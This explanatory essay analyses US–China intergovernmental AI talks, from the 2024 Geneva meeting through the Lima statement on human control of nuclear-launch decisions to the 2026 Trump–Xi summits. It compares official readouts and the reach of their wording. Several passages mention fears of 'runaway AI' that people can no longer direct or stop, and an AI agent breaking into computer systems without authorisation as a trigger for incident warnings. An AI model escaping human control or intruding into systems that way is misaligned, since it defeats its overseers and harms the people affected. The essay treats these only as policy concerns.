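# US–China official AI talks and the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

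## What was agreed, when, and the terms needed to follow it

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental talks on artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva on 14 May 2024. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government also co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI that year.

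These were small steps. Nobody signed a treaty, and neither country promised to stop anything it was openly doing. But the two governments lead the world in AI and distrust each other, and many proposals for handling AI's dangers assume that they will eventually have to agree on something much harder. The steps of 2024 therefore matter mostly as evidence about whether they could, though how strong that evidence is remains an open question.

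US and Chinese leaders kept discussing AI after Biden left office. Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and AI came up each time.

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi agree that their governments will hold talks on the risks of advanced AI |
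| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly | The Assembly adopts a US-drafted resolution on safe and trustworthy AI; China co-sponsors it |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials hold the first intergovernmental talks on AI and announce no agreement |
| 1 July 2024 | UN General Assembly | The Assembly adopts a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity; the US co-sponsors it |
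| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| 24–26 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi agree on a channel for warning of AI incidents and schedule the dialogue for November |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Xi calls for AI to stay under human control; a US official reports an agreement on human involvement in major military decisions |

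China's foreign ministry confirmed the Beijing agreement a few days after the summit (South China Morning Post, 2026), and both governments announced the Washington one (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while a Chinese spokesman called them an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Trump told reporters he dislikes the word "artificial" because it means fake. When US officials said "super intelligence" in late 2026, they therefore meant AI in general, though most technical writers keep the term for a system far more capable than any person.

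### Woodside

The first event in the table led to the others. Biden and Xi met in Woodside during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings of November 2023, when their countries' armed forces had largely stopped talking to each other. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they agreed to resume high-level military communication, including calls between theatre commanders, and to set up a working group against the trade in fentanyl and other synthetic drugs. On AI, they affirmed only the need to address the risks of advanced systems through talks between the two governments.

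Four days before the 2023 summit, the South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources as saying that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) reports that specialists doubted the word "ban" from the start, since neither government had shown any willingness to accept a binding restriction. The summit produced no ban, and the White House account of it did not connect AI with nuclear weapons. The newspaper was right about the subject, though. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI's role in nuclear command. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staff official, thought it an obvious place to begin, because "even the craziest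 dictator can probably agree." A year later, the leaders affirmed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons but did not agree to a prohibition.

### Accounts, promises and talks

Most of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from readouts, the summaries each government publishes. Unless otherwise stated, the other side has not agreed to a readout. For example, Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two readouts of the May 2026 Beijing summit and found that Washington had promoted a set of deals, while Beijing had promoted a doctrine. Both governments used the word "stability" but meant different things by it.

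The two governments' accounts differed more after Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese readout contains no such agreement. The English version from the state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military operations. It also omits Trump's proposal to cooperate in agriculture, energy and "super intelligence", which appears in the longer Chinese text by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President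 Trump"). The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly afterwards. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but a commitment that only one party reports is weaker evidence than one that both report, and a text the parties have agreed word for word is stronger evidence than either.

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, agreed on a declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. All three governments published similar versions, and Ozimek (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that they differed mainly in the order of the names. The full text in Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) does not mention AI.

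That declaration is also non-binding, meaning that it creates no legal duty and carries no penalty for breach. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no deadline or negotiating format and did not commit themselves to a treaty. Everything in the table above is also non-binding. Governments often prefer such commitments. Wang said that another non-binding document, a US-led declaration on military AI, "gives us some wiggle room", which is what campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons object to. A non-binding promise can still give officials something to cite in arguments at home and make a public reversal more awkward.

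In official talks, participants speak for their governments. The US delegation to Geneva came from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). In unofficial talks, scholars, business people or retired officials meet in a private capacity, so they can speak more freely but cannot make commitments for their governments. Many meetings fall in between. A week before the Shenzhen summit, representatives of US political parties and businesses met Chinese officials, academics and think-tank staff in Beijing, according to Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026). State media called the exchange candid and in-depth, which is much the same language governments use for official talks, so the list of participants is a better guide to whether a meeting was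 official.

### Who decides: the false alarm of 1983

Nuclear command and control ("nuclear C2") means the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders, and authorise and transmit a launch order. For instance, a satellite detects the heat of a missile launch, and a radar station looks for the rising missile. Officers judge whether the signals are real and brief the head of state, who may then order a launch. If so, crews in silos and submarines receive and authenticate the order.

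In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet Union's satellite warning centre south of Moscow. The system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. The computers rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov's job was to report it to his superiors, and Soviet leaders would then have had minutes to choose a response. He reported a malfunction instead. Years later he explained that he had doubted anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he knew the satellite system was new, and that the ground radars showed nothing. He also said he had never been certain. The alarm was false, caused by sunlight reflected from high clouds onto the satellites' sensors.

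Petrov's story supports having a human check the information leaders act on, which is slightly different from the usual lesson that a human must make the decision. He had no authority to launch anything, and the officers above him might have caught the error too. He controlled the information others would have used to decide. Had a program held his post and relayed the alarm as designed, a human leader would still have decided whether to use nuclear weapons, but based on a false report.

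Human control means that a person makes the decision, but statements differ on which decisions it covers. The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had earlier made a broader promise of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which covers Petrov's post as well as the leader's. The United States included that wording in the first version of its declaration on military AI in February 2023. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, told Breaking Defense that it was removed when other states hesitated. When Xi says that AI should always remain under human control, he is talking about the technology as a whole, and it is hard to say which decisions he means.

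Decision-support software, which gathers, filters or recommends information for the person who decides, is the most likely to fall between these definitions. Such a program might combine satellite and radar data and show a duty officer a 95 per cent likelihood of attack, with a ranked list of responses. The officer could still refuse and the leader would still give the order, so a government using the program could truthfully say that it was keeping to the Lima statement. Neither the wording of an agreement nor Petrov's good judgement on one night can settle the psychological question of whether another officer would act as he did, given such a confident assessment and a few minutes to think.

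Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping a commitment. New START, the treaty that capped the deployed strategic weapons of the United States and Russia until it expired in February 2026, let each side send inspectors to the other's bases at short notice to count the warheads on a chosen missile. The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen has nothing comparable. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work.

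### Five levels of coordination

"Coordination on AI" can mean a meeting in a hotel or inspectors in a data centre. The five levels below are ordered by how much each requires of the two governments.

1. Talking. Each government has to name a delegation, decide what its officials may say, and come back for another round. The cost is small, and mostly political: opponents at home may call it weakness, and either side can cancel when relations sour.

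2. A shared principle. The two sides have to settle on a sentence about what should or should not happen and be willing to own it in public. Each must first get the sentence past its own armed forces and lawyers. If both already behave as the sentence requires, nothing else has to change.

3. Warning of incidents. This is the first level that needs machinery. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to the job. He suggests as a likely trigger an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would look for serious physical or economic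 harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Both governments would also have to admit embarrassing failures to a rival, and quickly. A line that nobody staffs or trusts would meet the description and be of no use.

4. Exchanging testing practice. Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Each side would need an institution that tests such models and has something to teach. It would also have to decide what to hold back, because a good test for whether a model can help build a weapon reveals something about how to build one. Trump had said in September that, with the US ahead, he was "not looking to open it up".

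5. Verified limits on development or use. The governments would have to define what they were limiting, whether computing power, particular abilities or particular military uses. They would need legal power over their own companies and armed forces, and in the US a binding commitment would probably need Congress. They would have to let a rival check, and agree on what follows if the check fails. Trump ruled out even negotiating limits on the morning of the Washington summit, as the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reported.

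Two governments can reach the first two levels without changing anything they do, but from the third onwards each has to reveal something, and at the fifth each has to give something up. They do not have to reach the levels in order. For example, they can have a working incident line without agreeing on a shared principle.

The scale also measures depth but not breadth. The Lima statement is a shared principle about a single decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, and neither state had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. A principle of the same depth about how companies train their most capable models would affect commercial and military plans that matter a great deal to both governments. A larger agreement could therefore go deeper on nuclear weapons, cover more of AI, or do both, and evidence that the two states can do one is not necessarily evidence that they can do the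 other.

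## What the official texts say

### Two accounts of Geneva

The two governments described the Geneva talks in separate readouts. They did not issue a joint statement and had not planned one. Just before the talks, a US official told reporters that the delegations would exchange views on the technical risks of AI and would not pursue "any particular deliverables" (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*). The two sides also planned to discuss how each defines "risk" and "safety", but neither readout defines either word.

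The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) names the two Americans in charge as Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. It lists the Chinese agencies but no Chinese official. The Chinese foreign ministry's readout, which Geopolitechs (2024) translated from a ministry WeChat account, names both Americans as co-chairs alongside Yang Tao, the head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The English version on the Chinese government's website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), leaves out all three names. None of the three was a minister, and RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a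 commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, calls the officials "mid-level", which fits their titles better than the "high-level talks" in Han's headline.

The two readouts give matching lists of agencies. The Chinese officials who met the Americans came from the foreign ministry, the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry or an armed service, and neither readout mentions weapons. These two texts from May gave no reason to expect the sentence about nuclear weapons that came in November.

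Both governments wrote about AI's risks in very general terms. The day before the talks, the White House announced an exchange of views on the risks of "advanced AI systems", without listing any. Afterwards it reported that the US side had stressed the need for safe, secure and trustworthy AI and had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) pointed out that Watson, the NSC spokesperson, did not elaborate on those concerns. The phrase could refer to surveillance, cyberattacks, faked videos or military use, and the rest of the text does not clarify which. The Chinese readout is no more specific about the risks of AI as a technology.

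According to the official English version, the Chinese delegation objected to American "restrictions and repression" over AI. Geopolitechs translated the same Chinese words more mildly, as restrictions and pressure. RSIS took them to mean the US export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips and related technology. The US Department of Commerce, which administers those controls, had officials at the talks.

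Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. The White House readout included the US objection to Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese readout included China's objection to US restrictions. *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, an Associated Press report published by PBS, gives a fuller picture by combining the two. The complaints are the most concrete parts of either readout, and both concern the other government's conduct, although the announced subject of the talks was the risks of AI.

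The two sides also differed, in milder terms, over where global AI rules should be set. China wanted the United Nations to be "the main channel" and hoped for a global framework and standards with broad consensus. The White House also wrote of building a global consensus around safe and trustworthy AI, but did not say which institution should do this. Every state has a seat at the UN, including many that share China's view of US export controls, so the choice of forum affects whose position prevails.

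Only the Chinese readout describes what both sides recognised, which was little more than that AI brings opportunities as well as risks and that the two governments would keep carrying out what their presidents had agreed near San Francisco the previous November. The White House reported no shared conclusion, though it "affirmed the need to maintain open lines of communication on AI risk and safety". Neither government gave a date for another round, but China called the event the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue, which implies a second, while the White House called it talks.

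The governments had promised an exchange of views and both say they had one, so it would be unfair to call the Geneva talks a failure. The Geneva readouts are evidence of talking, but not of any higher level on the five-level scale. They are better evidence of what each government wanted outsiders to hear than of what happened in the meeting.

### The Lima passage, clause by clause

Six months later the two governments published much more similar texts. The White House (2024) readout of the Lima meeting has one three-sentence paragraph on AI. In the first sentence, the leaders built on their AI dialogue and their co-sponsorship of each other's UN resolutions, and affirmed the need to address AI's risks, improve its safety, cooperate internationally and promote AI for good. In the second, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the third,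 they said military AI in general should be developed prudently and responsibly, with careful thought about the risks.

Some early press reports left it unclear whether China had said the same. Reuters's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024) and Bloomberg's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* cited only the White House for the agreement. A reader who saw only these reports could reasonably have wondered whether Washington was announcing something Beijing would not confirm, which is roughly the situation after Shenzhen in 2026.

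China quickly confirmed the statement. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) contains the sentence in English. Its wording is identical from "the need to maintain" onwards, and the only difference is that the presidents "stressed" the need, whereas in the White House version they affirmed it. The page is timed 08:28 on 17 November. If that is Beijing time, it was still the evening of the 16th in Lima, a few hours after the presidents met. The reporters who cited only the White House had probably filed before the Chinese text appeared.

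On AI, however, that first Chinese readout contains less than the American one. It omits AI risks, AI safety and the whole sentence on military AI. At 12:04 the ministry posted a second text, a spokesperson's account called *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes everything missing from the first.

| What the presidents affirmed | White House readout | Chinese readout, 08:28 | Chinese overview, 12:04 |
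|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing with the risks of AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Making AI safer | Yes | No | Yes |
| International cooperation on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI for good, for all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |

In the later text, the ministry listed these points among the meeting's "common understandings", in the same order as the White House readout and, allowing for translation, in nearly the same words. Two press offices working independently would be unlikely to produce that match, so officials had almost certainly settled the wording beforehand. However, the governments did not issue it as a joint statement, and neither described it as agreed word for word. The matching texts are stronger evidence of agreement than a pair of ordinary readouts, but slightly weaker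 than a joint statement would be.

The ministry's 08:28 readout included the principle on nuclear weapons but omitted the words "AI safety" and any restraint on military AI. Its 12:04 readout included both. Analysts who saw only the first could plausibly have concluded that China had rejected language it was in fact willing to publish. An omission from a Chinese readout is therefore weak evidence of disagreement. The Chinese account of Shenzhen doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions, which counts only slightly against Bessent's version.

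The Chinese-language text matters because it is the one Chinese officials and officers will read. Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua filed the full readout from Lima, and a Zhengzhou city government website carries their dispatch, so the statement reached domestic as well as foreign readers. Like the first English readout, the Chinese text lacks the clauses on AI risks and military AI. The nuclear statement is the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance: 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. Word for word, it reads roughly "should maintain by-humans-control nuclear-weapon-use's decision".

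The Chinese clause can be read in two ways. The first reading, which matches the English, is that the two sides should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second is that they should uphold a decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. This is slightly broader, because "use" could include carrying out an order as well as giving it. The ministry's own English translation follows the first reading twice, and there is no sign that either government meant anything else. In treaties, lawyers resolve small differences like this by declaring both language versions equally authentic, but nobody did so here.

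Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short item on the Chinese government's website, gives another variation, in which the presidents want human control "instead of AI" over the decision. Neither the White House sentence nor the foreign ministry's contains the word "AI", though both governments were plainly thinking about AI, since the sentence appears in a passage about it. Taken literally, their wording would rule out both an advanced model and a simple electrical relay that launched missiles when a sensor tripped. The literal reading seems better, because the danger of a launch that nobody decided on does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is.

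The rest of the Lima readouts suggests that little else had changed since Geneva. The White House reported that Biden would keep preventing advanced US technology from being used to undermine national security. The Chinese ministry reported Xi's objection to "small yard, high fences", a reference to the US policy of export controls. According to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024), Xi criticized those controls in his opening remarks, while the press was still present. RSIS had argued in May that the two governments could never fully separate talks on AI from the state of their relations. In Lima they did so for at least one sentence, on human control of nuclear weapons, but it required neither side to concede anything in the dispute over chips. RSIS could still be right about agreements that require larger concessions.

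### How far the sentence reaches

The word "maintain" implies that humans already control the decision in both countries, so neither government was admitting to a problem or promising a change. "Human" could mean a president or a colonel to whom the president had delegated the authority. The statement does not define "control". "The need to" makes the sentence a statement of what ought to be the case rather than a promise, which would have begun with "we will".

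The narrowest phrase is "the decision to use". A nuclear attack involves a great deal besides that decision, and the sentence leaves most of it alone:

- Early warning. Software may judge whether an attack is under way.
- Targeting. Software may propose what to hit. If it also makes the final choice after a president has decided to use nuclear weapons in principle, a lawyer could argue either way about whether that choice is part of the decision.
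- Delivery systems. A missile, aircraft or submarine may steer itself, and even carry its warhead without a crew, provided that a person decides on its use.
- Conventional weapons. An autonomous non-nuclear strike on a missile base or a radar station could provoke a nuclear war without touching the sentence at all.

Press and expert paraphrases tend to broaden the sentence's meaning. Bloomberg wrote that neither country would turn over "control of nuclear weapons" to AI, a phrase that could include guarding, moving and aiming them. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) called it a statement on "keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions". Read literally, that would bar AI from advising on a launch, a restriction the presidents did not agree to. Chatham House seems to have been using shorthand, because the same article urges Trump and Xi to go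 beyond launch decisions and discuss how AI errors could cause a crisis to escalate. But readers who know the sentence only from such summaries will overestimate how much of the problem the two countries have dealt with.

The United States had already adopted broader wording than the Lima sentence. In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to the conference reviewing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The three governments pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a statement of US nuclear policy, makes a similar commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for such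 actions, and it covers the president's decisions both to start and to stop using nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence does not mention stopping, although a machine that people could not stop would be about as alarming as one that started by itself.

The important addition in both texts is "informing". The 2022 wording, unlike the Lima wording, covers whatever is used to inform a leader that an attack is coming, how large it is and what could be done about it. "Executing" extends human control to the people who carry out the order. In May 2024, according to RSIS, a State Department official had urged China to match the US commitment of 2022. If the official meant the whole commitment, China matched only the part about the decision itself, not the parts about informing and executing it.

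The 2022 wording is broader than Lima's but no more binding, and it has weaknesses of its own. It applies only to "critical" actions, and each government decides which those are. "Involvement" and "in the loop" are even looser than "control", since an officer who glances at a screen and presses a key is involved. The three governments were also describing their existing policy ("consistent with long-standing policy"), so they too were promising to carry on as before.

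### Three test cases

The difference between the wordings is easiest to see with particular machines.

A program that launches missiles when sensors report an attack, with no person giving an order at the time, breaks both the Lima sentence and the 2022 wording. The sensible reading of the Lima sentence is that a person has to decide about the attack in progress. A government that wanted to keep such a system could argue that its leader had controlled the decision in advance by switching the system on and setting the conditions under which it would fire. The Lima sentence does not say when the human has to exercise control, so the argument is not absurd, particularly if the leader switched the system on an hour earlier for fear of being cut off. But if turning a machine on counts as deciding whatever it later does, the sentence does not rule out any system.

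The Lima statement permits a program that reports incoming missiles and recommends that a president launch before they land. It permits this, like other decision support, because the president may refuse. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* estimates that a US president could have ten minutes between the first warning and the explosions. The statement sets no minimum time for the decision, so a president who approves the recommendation in thirty seconds complies as fully as one who spends all ten minutes arguing with it. It also doesn't require a second opinion, or that anyone be able to explain where the recommendation came from.

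The 2022 texts handle this case better, partly because they address how much time leaders have to decide. In their working paper, the three governments undertook to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". According to the Posture Review, the United States means to do this with forces that can absorb an attack and still retaliate, so the president does not have to fire on warning. The review also says that the most plausible crises would leave time for full deliberation. The Union of Concerned Scientists credits the review for saying that the president could wait, but objects that the forces are still set up so that the president might face a ten-minute decision, one that could not be undone if the information behind it were false. Both can be right, since the review describes likely scenarios and the critics are worried about the worst one, in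 which the machine's recommendation is most dangerous.

The 2022 wording would allow the adviser only if people controlled the preparation of its recommendations or at least took part in it, because a recommendation to launch is clearly a case of "informing" a decision. Having officers check the program's reasoning before it reached the president would meet this requirement, but putting its advice straight onto the president's screen would not. I think this is the only reading that gives "informing" any meaning.

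The hardest case is a program that only filters warning data. Satellites might pick up thousands of heat signals, and the program would discard nearly all of them as fires, industrial flares or sunlight and pass a handful to the duty officers. It would never recommend anything and would have no connection to a missile. The Lima sentence permits such a program, even if nobody supervises it, because the sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the filtering happens before that decision.

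Yet this program could mislead the officers and the president, however conscientiously they did their jobs. It might pass on a false alarm, fail to report a real attack, or leave out evidence that would expose a false alarm, such as the empty ground radar that helped Petrov to doubt his satellites in 1983. The Posture Review relies on "survivable and redundant sensors" to give high confidence that the United States would recognise an attack. Redundant sensors protect against the failure of one sensor, but less well against errors by a program that merges all their data into one assessment before a person has seen any of it.

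Whether the 2022 wording forbids an unsupervised filter depends on how its vaguest terms are read. Filtering seems "critical to informing" the decision, because it determines what everyone else sees. But a government could reply that the officers who receive the output provide the required human involvement, even though they never see what the filter discarded. That reply is weak, but nothing in the text rules it out. The broader 2022 wording therefore forbids an adviser that bypasses the staff but may allow the filter.

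The only part of the Lima text that applies to the adviser and the filter is its general sentence on developing military AI with prudence. A government could take that sentence as a reason to test such programs thoroughly and keep people watching them, but it could also install them immediately and say, with some justification, that it had considered the risks.

### Motives and compliance

The Public's Radio reported that China had never before made the statement on human control of nuclear weapons, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step. Two years earlier, the Posture Review had reported little progress with China on strategic dialogue and crisis management. The matching texts of 2024 are therefore good evidence that the two governments could agree on a sentence about nuclear weapons at all, which Chatham House thought was perhaps more important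 than the sentence itself.

The official texts are poor evidence of why China agreed, because the published sentence would be the same under several different explanations. In September 2024, Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling* reported that China had refused to join a wider group of states in a document on AI and nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi affirmed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons with Biden. Chinese officials may have disliked the earlier document's wording or the forum it came from, preferred to settle the matter directly with Washington, or changed their minds.

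The texts also don't show what either state's armed forces have done since. Neither government agreed to report on its systems or answer questions about them. A state that had secretly built an automatic launch system could have published the same Lima sentence as one that keeps a person in charge of every launch.

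## What the negotiators say happened

The published texts do not show how the two governments got from a meeting without results in May 2024 to a shared sentence in November. Several Americans who took part have since described how it happened, but most spoke long afterwards, some anonymously, and the senior ones' reputations depended on the result. The Chinese officials in the talks have said very little in public beyond their ministry's readouts, so their side has to come from those readouts, from Chinese scholars and, less satisfactorily, from what Americans say about them.

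### What Washington wanted from Geneva

US officials played down the talks beforehand. One told Han that each side would explain how it dealt with AI's risks at home. Another, briefing reporters for Radio Free Asia, compared the meeting to Cold War contacts with the Soviet Union and argued that "communication on critical AI risks can make the world safer" even when the two governments disagree on much else. Officials also stressed that US policies were not up for negotiation, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024).

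Tarun Chhabra, who had co-led the US delegation, repeated that condition at a conference in Washington on 24 June, six weeks after Geneva. The agenda for the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch* (2024) lists his session as on the record. The Washington Times (2024) quoted him as saying that the talks were not a venue "to negotiate our technology protection measures", which include the export controls on chips. He described them as a chance for each side to hear how the other saw AI's dangers, and as a line of communication to keep in reserve. On his account, Geneva was partly a way for officials to meet before an emergency, so that they would know whom to call.

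The same newspaper listed more ambitious American aims. Washington wanted the two sides to build a "risk hierarchy" for military AI and to exchange information on how they test and evaluate their systems. It also wanted China to commit to keeping humans in the loop for actions related to nuclear command and control. Exchanging testing information is at the fourth of the five levels of coordination, well above talking, and the nuclear commitment is broader than the one China accepted in Lima. So the officials who told the press to expect only an exchange of views hoped for much more, at least eventually.

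### Seven hours in a hotel

The meeting lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, which were soon dashed (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI, meaning systems that people can no longer direct or stop, as academic and almost theoretical, then quickly turned to export controls.

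The last part of this account is the best supported. Beijing announced at the time that its delegation had rebuked Washington over US restrictions, as the Associated Press reported the next day. Nobody disputes that the Chinese raised the subject, but only the attendees say that they turned to it quickly.

The claim about "high hopes" is less well supported. It fits the longer list of aims but not the briefings before the talks, and people who were disappointed tend to remember expecting more than they did. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, judges the same meeting less harshly. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), he concedes that Geneva produced no significant results but adds that the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. His concession is somewhat more credible because he has good reason to present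 the talks as a success. Neither government has published the list of risks.

Accounts differ on whether the Chinese officials meant what they said. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that they did. He said Beijing was mainly interested in spreading AI through its economy, so American talk of losing control seemed "a bit abstract" to it. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in highly capable AI, or as unaware of its dangers, as it claims. He thinks "academic" may have been a negotiating position. Remler could be one of the paper's four unnamed sources, in which case his interview and their account are not independent evidence.

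Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who follows Chinese AI policy and was not speaking for either delegation, offers evidence that supports Sullivan's account. In a May 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he compares two editions of a Chinese framework on AI risk. The framework was produced by two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which was represented in Geneva. The 2024 edition contained very little on the dangers that Americans class as AI safety, while the 2025 edition gave more space to misuse and loss of control. When Sheehan asked people involved why it had changed, they told him the subject was now on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. Officials who were still undecided in 2025 could easily have found the subject academic in 2024.

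Nuclear weapons also came up in Geneva, although neither readout mentions them. The Japan Times reported that both sides had stressed that they wanted to avoid a nuclear war started by a computer. The Washington Times reported that China had rejected limits on the use of AI in its nuclear forces. Both reports can be true, since a government may fear an accidental war and still refuse a commitment that its rival has drafted. The Washington Times report needs some care, because it quotes Chhabra on the American position but describes the Chinese refusal, and its place in the Geneva talks, in the paper's own words. China chose that September to stay out of a wider group's document on AI and nuclear weapons, which makes the report more believable but does not confirm it.

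### The talks as Beijing saw them

From Beijing's point of view, the talks were about chips, though the American accounts make the Chinese delegation sound as though it changed the subject by raising them. The United States wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while restricting China's access to the hardware needed to build it, and had announced in advance that it would not negotiate over the restrictions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in unofficial US–China talks on AI, told Reuters reporter Laurie Chen in 2026 that China probably wants Washington to distinguish "between AI governance and technological containment". Sun was guessing at his government's wishes before another summit, not describing Geneva, but his point is close to the complaint in the Chinese readout of 2024.

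Some of what American officials have said makes the suspicion easier to understand. Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that export controls were meant to give the United States an advantage at the frontier of AI and to avoid handing a competitor something it could use against America. He denied any wish to deprive Chinese people of civilian benefits such as AI doctors. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, spoke at the same conference as Chhabra, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024). He said the purpose of Biden's China diplomacy in general was "to create the space for a more competitive approach" by explaining that American measures had limits. Doshi meant this as reassurance, but a Chinese official could reasonably have taken it to mean that the talks were there to make the chip controls easier to keep.

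Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". Americans have a similar fear, the paper reports, because many in Washington now believe that China outmaneuvered them in earlier deals on trade and cybersecurity.

Chinese leaders have since become much more open about the risk of losing control of AI. Xi warned of it in June 2026 and said a month later that countries must keep AI under human control, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. In September China's spy chief wrote that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that the article matched what Xi's government was saying in private (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, 2026). These statements are good evidence of Chinese thinking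 in 2026 but weak evidence of what nine officials believed in Geneva, because they followed two years of rapid progress in AI, including the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities, to selected users.

### A year for one sentence

The Biden administration first sought an understanding on AI and nuclear weapons at the Woodside summit in November 2023, but failed to reach one. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, which relies on the New York Times, Biden's aides said afterwards that Sullivan would keep discussing the issue with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official, and the two sides set up no formal discussions.

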